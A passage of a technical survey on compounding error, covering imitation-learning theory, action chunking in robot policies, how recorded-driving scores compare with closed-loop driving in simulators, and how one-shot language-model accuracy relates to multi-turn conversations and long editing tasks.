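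Both results rely on records that leave part of the space unexplored. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a bound for the case where the expert's situations are spread smoothly enough over the surrounding region, for instance because someone adds random noise to the expert's actions. The extra loss is then at most the recorded error times a factor linear in T, plus a term for the thinly covered edges. Errors also did not explode in Walker2d, which has continuous actions too, so exponential growth is a possibility to rule out, not the usual expectation.

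### The bounds at 100 steps

Suppose the engineers have n = 10,000 recorded runs of 100 steps each and N ≈ 22,000 candidate policies, so (ln N)/n is about 0.001. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1. The table leaves out constant factors and minor logarithmic terms. For continuous actions, it assumes that a policy learned from the same runs also has a total error of 0.001 over a recorded run.

| Method and assumptions | Growth | Extra cost per run |
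|---|---|---|
| Cloning analyzed by per-step error; deterministic expert among the candidates | T² ln N/n | at most 10 |
| Logarithmic loss; same expert; shared parameters | T ln N/n | at most 0.1 |
| Logarithmic loss; same expert; separate rule for each step, with 22,000 options each | T² ln N/n | at most 10 |
| DAgger with 10,000 live runs; same expert; shared parameters; any mistake costs at most 1 to undo | T ln N/n | at most 0.1 |
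| Logarithmic loss; expert partly random but among the candidates; shared parameters | T√(ln N/n) | at most 3.2 |
| Same, but the best candidate is at distance D = 0.01 from the expert | T√(ln N/n + TD²) | at most 10 |
| Continuous actions; stable system; smooth policy; poorly spread records | 1.05^T × recorded error | at least 0.13 in the worst case |
| Continuous actions; unstable system with at least 43 dimensions | 2^T × recorded error | at least 1 in the worst case, the theorem's cap |

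Restoring the constants and setting δ to 0.05 raises the limit for the logarithmic loss from 0.1 to about 1.1. The last two rows give damage that some problem actually produces, while the other rows give limits that no problem meeting the assumptions exceeds. The stable continuous case still looks mild at 100 steps, but at 200 steps 1.05^T is over 17,000.

### Does it help a robot to look less often?

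Robot policies commonly predict a sequence of actions from one observation and carry out several before taking another. A popular explanation for why this works is that errors compound less when the policy makes fewer decisions. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, mostly in simulation, with policies given only the two latest camera frames.

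In a furniture assembly task, policies trained on human demonstrations did best when they carried out about six actions per observation. When the demonstrations came instead from a program whose actions depended only on what the policy could observe, one action per observation worked best. When the program also did things that required memory, such as pausing for a set number of steps, carrying out more actions per observation helped again.

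They also tried to reduce compounding error directly. With only 100 demonstrations from the program without memory, taking four actions per look worked best, which suggests compounding error mattered there. Increasing the demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 changed the best number of actions per look only slightly. Three rounds of DAgger-style corrections made no noticeable difference when the expert relied on memory.

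Letting the policy see more past frames removed the need for bursts of actions. On a real robot that had to tip a single pill out of a bottle, the policy that saw two frames succeeded in 10 of 20 trials when it took two actions per look and in 15 when it took eight. The policy that saw eight frames succeeded in 18 trials with two actions per look and in 12 with eight. These rates are uncertain with only 20 trials each, but the simulated tasks followed the same pattern. A policy that sees only two frames can't represent an expert who uses memory, so this looks like misspecification again.

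Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, give compounding error a larger role, but not because bursts involve fewer decisions. They had a policy choose a new action at every step from an observation several steps old. On 90 simulated tasks it succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 89% for bursts and 69% for an ordinary policy. They attribute this to older observations reflecting fewer of the policy's own errors. For smooth, deterministic systems, they prove that a delay of k steps lowers the worst-case factor from 2^T to about (k+1)^(T/k), and that bursts of k actions do no better. At 100 steps with k = 10, the factor falls from 10^30 to 26 billion, which is still too large to be a useful guarantee. On four other tasks, a fixed delay did worse than bursts, and only a randomly varying delay came close.

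The two studies' findings on compounding error may differ partly because the studies used different amounts of data. Each of the 90 tasks had 50 demonstrations, fewer than the 100 at which Zeng and colleagues also saw an effect.

### What a recorded test can guarantee

For discrete actions and a deterministic expert, the quantity to measure is ρ, the share of held-out runs in which the policy departs from the expert at least once. If a deterministic policy matches all of 1,000 held-out runs, ρ is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, and the extra cost over 100 steps is below 0.3. For a policy that outputs probabilities, the total logarithmic loss per run also works. A policy with a loss of ℓ on a run has a chance of 1 − e^−ℓ of departing from it, which is never more than ℓ. With L as the average loss per run:

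$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T\rho\le J(\pi^*)+TL$$

This requires held-out runs that had no influence on the policy, and an environment that behaves the same in use as it did during recording. It doesn't require the policy class to contain the expert, or any particular training method. Those conditions affect whether training can make ρ small, but they don't change what a small ρ implies about performance.

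Per-step accuracy can't replace ρ, because it doesn't distinguish scattered mistakes from bunched ones. If steering is a choice among a few fixed commands, a policy that is right 99.9% of the time, with its mistakes spread at random, departs from the expert in 99.75% of runs of the ten-minute, 6,000-picture drive. It could do worse than the expert for anywhere from none of the drive to nearly all of it. A low ρ shows from records alone that a policy performs nearly as well as the expert, but a high ρ, which is usual on long tasks, doesn't show that it performs badly. The policy may recover from its mistakes or have chosen a different action that was just as good.

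If the expert may act differently in the same situation, part of the logarithmic loss comes from the expert's unpredictability. The tester then needs the expert's action probabilities to estimate the Hellinger distance between the two sets of runs. Those probabilities are available if the expert is a teacher model, but not if it is a human driver.

With continuous actions, the distance between the policy's actions and the expert's limits how much worse the policy performs than the expert, provided the system damps disturbances while that policy is in control. Engineers can't confirm this condition from records of the expert. Foster and colleagues found that policies trained on squared error in Walker2d could have nearly the same validation loss but earn very different rewards. The settings of the motor controller that carries out a robot's commands also matter. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning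 Under PD Control*, bounds the chance of failure by the validation loss multiplied by the amount the controller amplifies errors, so an engineer who picks the settings with the lowest validation loss may get a less reliable robot.

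## Do scores on recorded driving predict driving?

Researchers can test directly whether a driving model's held-out scores predict how well it drives. They score the model on recordings and then let it drive, usually in a simulator, where a crash does no harm.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, made the first systematic comparison of scores on recorded driving with actual driving performance. They trained 45 neural networks to steer a car in CARLA, a city traffic simulator, by copying an automated expert with access to the map and the position of every other vehicle. The networks differed in depth, loss function and amount of training data, which ranged from 12 minutes of driving to 80 hours. They saved each network at eleven points during training and measured its steering error on recordings of the expert. Then they tested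 it on 25 simulated trips in which it controlled only the steering, including trips in a town and weather that were absent from its training data.

For recordings from a single forward-facing camera, the correlation between squared steering error and the share of trips completed had a magnitude of only 0.39, so a straight line accounts for about 15% of the variation in driving success. The magnitude was 0.54 when the recordings included noise in the expert's steering, and 0.77 when they included pictures from two side cameras. These figures cover only the half of the networks with the lower error. Including the rest might have raised them, since correlations tend to be weaker over a narrow range of scores.

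### Off-course views

A forward-facing camera on the expert's car mostly shows the road from the middle of the lane. The side cameras point 30 degrees to the left and right, so their pictures resemble the view from a car that has veered off and needs to steer back. Adding noise while the expert drives also produces examples of recovery, because it pushes the car off its line and the expert corrects the deviation, as Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Survey of End-to-End Driving*. They warn that this might be too dangerous on real roads. A test set with such pictures covers some of the situations that a network's own mistakes would produce, even though the network never drives.

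Codevilla and colleagues also examined two networks with similar steering error. One, trained on the forward camera alone with squared-error loss, crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. The other, trained on all three cameras with absolute-error loss, completed most trips. Their predictions on the recording looked much alike, except that the network that crashed made one large, brief error in the middle of a turn. An error that short barely changes an average over thousands of pictures.

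Squared error also gives a single miss of 0.5 the same weight as a hundred misses of 0.05, although a small, steady bias can take a car off the road too. Codevilla and colleagues therefore tried a thresholded error, the share of pictures on which the predicted angle â misses the expert's angle a by at least a tenth of its size:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,|\hat a_i-a_i|\ge 0.1\,|a_i|\,\big]$$

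On the one-camera recordings, this type of error had a correlation of 0.64 with driving success. The study then tested whether error could help an engineer choose a setting, such as the depth of the network. In 12 such comparisons, the network with the lowest squared error was the best driver 6 times, and the one with the lowest thresholded error was the best 10 times. Picking at random would have got almost 5 right. Chance may have decided some of these comparisons, because each network made only 25 trips. In one comparison, the better network completed 23 trips and the other completed 22.

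### Copying the car's own motion

Many later researchers tested driving models on nuScenes, a collection of recorded street drives. The model plans the car's path for the next three seconds, and its score is the distance between that path and the one the human driver took. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, gave a small network only a driving command and data on the car's current motion, such as its speed and acceleration, with no camera images. Its plans were off by 0.35 meters on average. The best versions of two leading camera-based models, VAD and UniAD, were off by 0.37 and 0.46 meters.

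The car drives more or less straight ahead in 73.9% of nuScenes, so a model can score well by continuing the current motion. That motion also reflects what the human driver has already seen and decided. The driving model VAD had learned to depend on it, so its plans hardly got worse when Li and colleagues blanked out all its cameras. They didn't let any of the models drive, so their experiment shows how little the score depended on seeing the road, but not how badly the models would have driven.

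*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compares the two kinds of test using nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. The simulator gives planners an accurate map and the exact positions of other road users, so perception errors can't explain their failures. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Match with recorded human driving | Driving among replayed traffic | Driving among traffic that responds |
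|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open, a small network that sees only the lane's centerline and its own motion | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| IDM, a rule for following the car ahead, over twenty years old | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed, which simulates 15 variants of that rule and picks the best | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid, which adds a learned correction to PDM-Closed | 84 | 93 | 92 |

PDM-Open predicted the human driver's path best but drove worst, because its small errors accumulated until it left the road. IDM sometimes took a different lane from the human driver and lost points for this on the recorded test, although its lane was just as good.

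PDM-Hybrid shows that a score on recorded driving can be a poor guide to how a car drives. Its learned correction doubled the score on recordings without changing how the car drove, because the correction changes only the part of each plan after the first two seconds, and the simulator's controller doesn't use that part.

The nuPlan benchmark paper, *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), found the same split between learned and rule-based planners. It cautions that the simulator's responsive traffic follows a rule similar to IDM's, which may favor IDM. But IDM did about as well among replayed traffic in Dauner and colleagues' tests, so this advantage can't explain much of the reversal.

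### Better scores from recordings

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that still uses recorded scenes but no longer rewards closeness to the human's path. It simulates the model's plan for four seconds while other traffic follows its recording, and computes:

$$\text{no collision}\times\text{on the road}\times\frac{5\,(\text{time to collision})+2\,(\text{comfort})+5\,(\text{progress})}{12}$$

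A crash makes the score zero, much as it would end a real drive. This score tracked closed-loop results in nuPlan better than nuPlan's own score on recordings did. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the second version, which adds another four-second plan, made from views rendered in advance around the place the human driver had reached after the first four seconds. Like Codevilla and colleagues' side cameras, these views show the road from slightly off course. The new scores correlated strongly with closed-loop results in nuPlan.

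There is good evidence that the NAVSIM score can rank models. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for eight models on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes in CARLA. They found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two sets of scores. In a set of seven models, they found no significant correlation between distance from the human driver's path and closed-loop performance.

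With only eight models, a 95% interval for the 0.90 runs from about 0.5 to nearly 1. The ranking was also least reliable at the top. Three models scored 91.6, 92.0 and 93.5 on NAVSIM, but 67, 89 and 83 on Bench2Drive. SafeDrive, which scored the 67, had the best scores of all eight for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Wang and colleagues think it drove too cautiously, which lowers a score only a little over four seconds but a lot over a whole route, where a slow car misses green lights and runs out of time. They also cite a study by Waymo, a robotaxi operator, in which loss on recordings tracked failures in closed-loop driving as one kind of network grew, but the relationship did not hold across different kinds. A recorded score may therefore be more useful for comparing versions of one model than for comparing rival designs.

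*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, October 2025) repeated Codevilla and colleagues' study under harder conditions. It tested 82 models on CARLA routes that averaged 1.5 kilometers, with a driving score that also counted collisions and other infractions. The thresholded error now had a correlation of only 0.56 with driving. For another of Codevilla and colleagues' measures, which checks only whether the model steers in the same direction as the expert (left, right or straight), the correlation fell from 0.65 to 0.22.

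Aich and colleagues propose giving more weight to errors on pictures where the model is unsure. They run the model several times on each picture with random parts of the network switched off, take the variance u of its answers, and multiply its error by a power of u. They reason that a model is unsure in rare and difficult situations, where driving failures tend to begin. The resulting measure correlated with the driving score at 0.69, and at 0.80 when they estimated u from several separately trained networks. However, all 82 models were variants of one design, and Aich and colleagues tuned the measure's weights. In trials on small real vehicles, the measure did best in short, staged tests with traffic lights and obstacles, but the ordinary average error predicted the driving score better on a longer outdoor route.

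### Right-angle turns

By late 2026 the leading models scored close to the human driver on NAVSIM. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models can make an ordinary turn of about 90 degrees at a junction. They took 269 turns from three simulators, HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey, which reconstruct photorealistic scenes from recordings of real drives. The human driver in each recording had made the turn. A model fails if it leaves the road, causes a collision, stalls, doesn't take the turn or never reaches the junction.

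They tested six released models and one they had trained themselves. In the table, a simulator is in bold if the model's developers trained the model on it or reported results on it.

| Model | NAVSIM score, version 2 | Turns passed, AlpaSim | Turns passed, Odyssey | Turns passed, HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | none | 4% | 9% | 57% |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13% | 38% | **54%** |
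| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | **68%** |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | none | **66%** | 28% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | **54%** | 41% | 51% |
| Gao and colleagues' model | 88.7 | **76%** | 56% | 47% |
| Replay of the human drive | 94.5 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

NAVSIM contains 2,406 moments at which the human driver was about to turn or already turning. The four released models with a NAVSIM score planned 86–95% of these acceptably, under a stricter rule than the simulators use. When the same models drove in the simulators, they passed only 9–68% of turns. Across the six released models, nine in ten failed turns involved no at-fault collision with another vehicle, so other traffic was seldom the reason. Gao and colleagues' own model planned 84% of the NAVSIM turns acceptably, less than any of those four, but it passed the most turns on AlpaSim and Odyssey.

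Recordings make turning easier because the car's motion already reflects the human driver's decisions. In about half of the NAVSIM samples the car is already in mid-turn, and every model continues the motion. DrivoR, for example, responds to turn commands mainly at low speed. This works in a recording because the human has already slowed down. When DrivoR controlled the car on HUGSIM, it approached the turns it missed at about 31 kilometers an hour and usually went straight on. For 110 of these missed turns, Gao and colleagues gave the model a false speed of 7 kilometers an hour. It then turned on 63 of them but completed only 33 without failing.

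NAVSIM also penalizes a missed turn very little, because a car that plans to go straight at the start of a turn is usually still on the road four seconds later. When Gao and colleagues tested a version of garage without route information, its NAVSIM score fell by less than half a point, but the share of turns it passed in the simulators fell by 7 to 29 percentage points.

### Why the turns fail

On HUGSIM, Gao and colleagues ran each turn from eight starts that differed slightly in position, direction or speed. Most models had mixed results on 23–41% of the turns, passing from some starts and failing from others. The failing drives mostly looked like the successful ones ten meters before the junction, but the car's heading drifted inside it.

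To test whether heading was the cause, they took turns that a model had passed and rotated the car by 4 degrees as it entered the junction. Rotating it in one direction made garage fail 3 of 17 turns, their own model 5 of 27, and WA-JEPA 14 of 44. The harmful direction depended on the model, and rotating the car the other way caused no failures. Shifting the car sideways by 5 centimeters caused one failure in 176 runs. This was a very mild test of position, because a car that keeps a heading error of 4 degrees is 70 centimeters off line after ten meters.

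They also tried to rescue failed turns by rotating each of the model's plans to cancel the car's heading error, typically by less than 2 degrees. This rescued 36 of 71 turns, while rotations of the same size in random directions rescued 3. The correction relies on knowing the human's path, so no model could use it on the road, but it shows that many failed plans needed only a small change in the right direction.

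Compounding error is part of the explanation. When garage planned from the human's positions at AlpaSim junctions, 2–3% of its plans left a one-meter corridor around the human's path. From positions it had reached itself, 12% did. But the first bad plan typically came when the car was only 23 to 52 centimeters from the human's path, closer than the cars usually were during successful turns. That doesn't fit well with the usual account, in which mistakes carry a car into ever stranger situations. Errors also accumulate on straight roads, but there the models usually steer back. On Odyssey, four of the models completed 87–91% of straight stretches but only 33–56% of turns. In the theory's terms, the harm from a single wrong action depends on where the car makes it, and at junctions these models correct too little.

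Gao and colleagues tested several other explanations, including late commands, inaccurate routes, infrequent planning and flaws in the rendered images. None accounted for the failures, though some of these tests covered only about a dozen turns. The tests did not establish whether some cars enter the junction too fast.

### Training on the policy's own situations

Gao and colleagues' model began as the lane-keeping network of openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system that isn't designed for turns at junctions. As released, the network passed 19% of the AlpaSim turns. They trained only 5% of its parameters. Training on recorded human drives raised the pass rate to 51%. Further training with DAgger, in which a teacher labels situations that the policy itself has reached, raised it to 76%. The pass rate also rose in simulators they hadn't trained in, from 11% to 56% on Odyssey and from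 3% to 47% on HUGSIM.

The DAgger stage also added training steps and rules controlling the car's speed. Removing the rules made no clear difference to the turns. Removing the samples that the teacher had labeled in situations the policy itself had reached lowered performance by 9 percentage points on AlpaSim, 14 on Odyssey and 15 on HUGSIM. These samples therefore account for only part of the improvement.

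Next they pushed the car off its line near junctions and taught the policy to return. After this training it handled 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a version trained for equally long without them. But it didn't get better at turns without a push, and its pass rate on HUGSIM was 17 percentage points lower. Off-course examples made recorded scores more informative in Codevilla and colleagues' study, but here they were a poor substitute for the situations the policy got into by itself. The comparison rests on a single training run.

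### Driving tests that disagree

Letting a model drive does not give a definitive score, because results differ widely between simulators. WA-JEPA passed more turns than any other model on HUGSIM but fewer than one in ten on AlpaSim. The five models with a bold entry in the table passed an average of 64% of turns on the simulator where their entry is bold and 36% on the other two. One possible reason is that developers keep whichever version does best on the simulator they use, which is a form of tuning on the test set. The inputs may also matter, because Gao and colleagues had to synthesize some camera views for models trained with different cameras, and in the worst case 62% of a rear view was black.

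Even their own model's lead on Odyssey came mostly from reaching junctions other models didn't reach. On the 46 turns every model reached, it passed 47% and came fifth, although none of the differences was statistically clear. The HUGSIM results are also less certain than 99 turns would suggest, because the turns come from only 22 places. Only 4 of the 21 pairs of models differed clearly.

Overall closed-loop scores also rank models differently from scores on recordings. *Lao Siji* (2026), which also adapts openpilot, compared six models and found that DrivoR, which ranked first on NAVSIM, came no higher than third on any closed-loop benchmark. Two of the six had trained in the simulator used by one of those benchmarks, so part of the difference in rankings could again come from their familiarity with it.

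A closed-loop score also depends on the controller, the software that turns plans into steering and braking. In one test on Odyssey, Gao and colleagues switched to a controller like AlpaSim's, and their model completed only 6 of 12 turns that it had previously driven cleanly. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) suggests that recorded and live results also differ because a plan can match the human's positions closely and still be hard for a controller to follow. Its method, which refines the planned path, won a driving competition on HUGSIM.

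Whether recorded scores predict driving also depends on how the driving is scored. Wang and colleagues report that one model, Hydra-NeXt, scores 66 on the Bench2Drive routes if slow driving counts against it and 74 if slowness is reported separately. In Codevilla and colleagues' study, two measures of live driving, the average share of a trip completed and the distance driven between infractions, had a correlation of only 0.44, so no score from recordings could predict both perfectly. Testers therefore have to decide which aspect of driving they care about before looking for a score that predicts it.

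Many models also do well in closed-loop tests by taking a shortcut. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), a critique of Bench2Drive, cites evidence that models given target points along the route learn to steer toward them, which partly explains some gains credited to better network designs. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends supporting any general claim about a model with at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test in which other traffic reacts.

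Human drivers don't yet have a fair score on these simulators either. HUGSIM adds vehicles to most of its scenarios, and in a quarter of all scenarios one of them steers at the car being tested. A replay of the recorded human drive, which can't swerve or brake for the added vehicles, scores 0.88 out of 1 in scenarios without them and 0.15 in scenarios with them. Gao and colleagues plan to have people drive the turns in all three simulators, under the same rules as the models.

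## Do one-shot scores predict conversations and long tasks?

A language model in a long conversation is in much the same position as the car, because its own earlier replies become part of its next input. The simplest way to forecast how it will do on a long task is to start from its accuracy p on a single step. If every step succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before, and any mistake ruins the task, then:

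$$\Pr(\text{success over } t \text{ steps})=p^t \qquad\qquad H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

H_s is the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to s. A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy has a 90% chance. H_0.5 is about 69 steps for the first model and 693 for the second. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this calculation to argue that a gain that looks small on a one-shot benchmark can make a model capable of much longer tasks.

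The forecast assumes that accuracy is constant and independent from step to step, and that the model never repairs a mistake. It is too high if mistakes lead to further mistakes, and too low if the model can repair them.

### Is the failure rate constant?

Toby Ord applied the same idea to AI agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He measured a task's length by how long a human takes to do it. If the failure rate is constant, doubling the length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task. Ord called the evidence only suggestive. In 2026, after further analyses of how success falls with task length, he concluded that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on.

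Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success rates by task length can't establish that an agent's failure rate declines during a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with 99.9% accuracy per step, and half are hard, with 98%. The agent completes 66% of 50-step tasks. Squaring that gives 43% for 100-step tasks, but the agent completes 52%. The failure rate seems to decline, although it is constant within every task, because the successes at 100 steps are mostly easy tasks.

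Running each task twice helps tell the two explanations apart. If the failure rate is constant within tasks, the share of 50-step tasks that the agent passes twice in a row should equal the share of 100-step tasks that it passes once. In the example, both are 52%. But this comparison assumes that the first 50 steps of a 100-step task are no harder than a 50-step task. Zhao tested that assumption in four experiments with two open reasoning models. In each, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the same opening steps. The largest part of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompts for longer tasks.

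### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues built a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models almost always got the first turn right. Yet when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

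To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers in the chat history so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more mistakes they planted, the more new ones the model made. When the history contained no mistakes, small models still did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, while very large ones stayed nearly perfect. Larger models therefore handled long histories better, but past mistakes still caused them to make new ones.

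Reasoning before answering kept earlier mistakes from lowering later accuracy. Qwen3 models that reasoned first were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. GPT-5, which also reasoned first, could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. If its mistakes were independent and it never repaired any, it would have made only about one mistake per 10,000 steps.

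Reasoning has helped less reliably on harder problems. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models a wrong draft solution to a competition maths problem and asked them to check it before solving the problem themselves. Most open-weight models lost 10 to 20 percentage points, and GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 18% on one set of problems. Telling the models that the draft was wrong didn't restore their accuracy. In a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, their new solutions also resembled the wrong draft in structure. The strongest models were much less affected: GPT-5 lost at most about 6 points on any of the maths sets, and Gemini 3 Pro about 4. By early 2026, this gap had nearly closed for leading models on competition maths.

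The gap between one-shot and conversational performance hasn't closed everywhere. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares accuracy on individual spatial puzzles with and without two wrong answers earlier in the conversation. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.52, so one-shot success on a puzzle did not reliably predict success after mistakes.

A single figure for how long a model lasts before failing doesn't show what went wrong. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) therefore scored separate parts of each step in a 400-record task. For each record, the model had to write a running count, add two numbers and flag any code it had seen before. Qwen3-8B, answering without reasoning, made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. It got sums wrong at a fairly steady rate of about 0.4% per step. Its error rate in recognising repeated codes rose from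 0.2% before step 200 to 1.1% after it. Part of that rise came from the design, because repeats separated by 150 or 300 steps could only occur late in the run. But false alarms also rose, from 1 in 3,860 new codes to 39 in 3,740.

The count was reliable only when nothing disturbed it. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs. In another experiment, Serval added 10 to one count in the model's own history. The model carried the error forward in all 20 runs, correctly adding 1 to a wrong number each time, much as in the lamp example. Repeating the true count before every message returned the model to the correct count within two steps. These results come from one small model, but they show that a constant failure rate can fit one part of a task and not another.

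### One message or several

People often reveal what they want a little at a time. To measure how much this hurts models' performance, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 instructions from one-shot benchmarks into pieces. In one example, the user first asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. Each conversation ended when the tested model answered correctly or the pieces ran out.

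Across 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores averaged 39% lower when the instruction was split across several messages than when the model received the original in one message. Listing all the pieces in a single message lowered scores by only about 5%, so splitting the instruction had lost little information. Models tended to guess at missing details, offer a full solution too early and then build on it. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others.

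Laban and colleagues ran every task ten times per model and setting to separate ability from reliability. Best-case ability, the 90th percentile of the ten scores, fell by 16% in conversations. Unreliability, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, rose by 112%, to about 50 points. Grading explains part of this pattern, because four of the six kinds of task were pass or fail. On those tasks, a model that succeeds in 7 of 10 runs gets a perfect best case and a worst case of zero. So the result mainly shows that models could still solve most tasks in some runs.

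These figures may not match the losses in real conversations, because the users were simulated. The simulated users always supplied all the information eventually and never changed their minds, so Laban and colleagues expect real losses to be larger. But the simulated users also never pointed out a wrong guess, as a real user might, and such corrections could make real losses smaller.

Those models are now out of date. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test in early 2026 and found that the average loss fell only from 39% to 33%, though some models lost just 10 to 20% on Python tasks. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, tested newer models on 414 of the same tasks. The table gives the percentage each model got right when the instruction came in one message and when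 it was split over several.

| Model | Code | Database queries | Tool calls | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96 → 93 | 94 → 43 | 87 → 41 | 95 → 77 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 → 88 | 94 → 42 | 95 → 51 | 95 → 65 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99 → 99 | 99 → 42 | 98 → 38 | 97 → 73 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98 → 95 | 93 → 36 | 94 → 38 | 98 → 56 |

For code, three of the four models have nearly closed the gap. For the other tasks it remains wide, though the test may exaggerate it. Chen and colleagues graded only the last reply, whereas Laban and colleagues accepted a correct answer at any point. Also, five of the eight models in the full study, including one with only 27 billion parameters, scored between 42% and 43% on database queries. Such different models may have scored so similarly because of how the test splits or grades those tasks.

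The progress on code is also fragile. When Chen and colleagues added two clarifying messages that did not change the task, Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 88% to 58% on code and Gemini 3.7 Flash from 99% to 68%, while the other two models stayed at 90% or above. Programs that have to grow over a conversation are harder still. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models over eight rounds of changing requirements. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the programs lost some behavior that had been correct earlier, and later rounds rarely restored it.

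Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested how much of the loss comes from the model's own replies. They replayed finished conversations with every earlier reply replaced by the word "Acknowledged". On pass-or-fail tasks, 51% of the failed conversations then succeeded, while 15% of the successful ones failed. Scores on tool calls rose by 22 points on average, but scores on code fell by 13, perhaps because the models could no longer build on their earlier drafts. Of the five models tested, Grok 4.5 scored highest with complete instructions, but GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell least when the instructions came in pieces.

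Training can reduce the performance lost when instructions are split across turns. *Found in Conversation* (2026) used a model's own answers to fully stated instructions to teach it to answer split ones, and raised Llama-3.1-8B from 45% to 72%.

### From two edits to twenty

In long editing jobs, mistakes can accumulate in the document even if the model starts each edit with no memory of the last one. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had models make a change, such as splitting an account book into one file per category, and then reverse it in a fresh session. A perfect model would restore the original document. After ten round trips, or 20 interactions, three leading models of early 2026 had corrupted about 25% of the content on average. Python code was the exception, and 17 of 19 models preserved it almost perfectly.

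Here the independent-step forecast is too low. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.8% after one round trip, which implies 72% after ten, but it ended at 81%. The forecast also doesn't account for differences between models. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both began at about 91%, which implies around 40% after ten, but they ended at 48% and 64%. One possible reason scores fell less than forecast is that most jobs reused the same few edits, which may have repeatedly damaged the same parts of the document.

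The early scores did rank the models well. Across all 19, the rank correlation between scores after 2 and after 20 interactions is 0.97. As with the image benchmarks, a buyer could mostly rely on a short test to choose a model, but not to estimate how much damage to expect from it.

### Recovering from mistakes

If an agent repairs a share r of its mistakes before they do lasting harm, the forecast becomes:

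$$\Pr(\text{success over } t \text{ steps})=\big[1-(1-p)(1-r)\big]^t$$

A system with 99% accuracy per step has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps if it repairs none of its mistakes. Repairing half of them raises the chance to 61%. Repairing nine in ten raises it to 90%, the same as making a tenth as many mistakes.

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, studied how often agents corrected their own mistakes in 1,259 recorded runs on websites and desktop software. The agents corrected 725 of their 1,403 mistakes without help, typically within two or three steps. They corrected 55% of mistakes on desktop tasks and 33% on web tasks. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 46% and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 66%. Agents completed 60% of the tasks on which they corrected every mistake, and 21% of those on which they corrected none. Part of that difference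 may be due to some tasks being easier, but an uncorrected mistake doesn't always cause an agent to fail the task.

Interaction can also give an agent information that a one-shot test lacks. If a coding agent writes a correct program 60% of the time and can run tests that reveal any failure, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed about 94% of the time. An assistant booking a table for dinner can ask how many people are coming, whereas in a one-shot test it would have to guess. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) measured a modest benefit of this kind in models that search documents before answering. Splitting a question over several messages let them search repeatedly, which recovered part of the accuracy they had lost because of the rewording.

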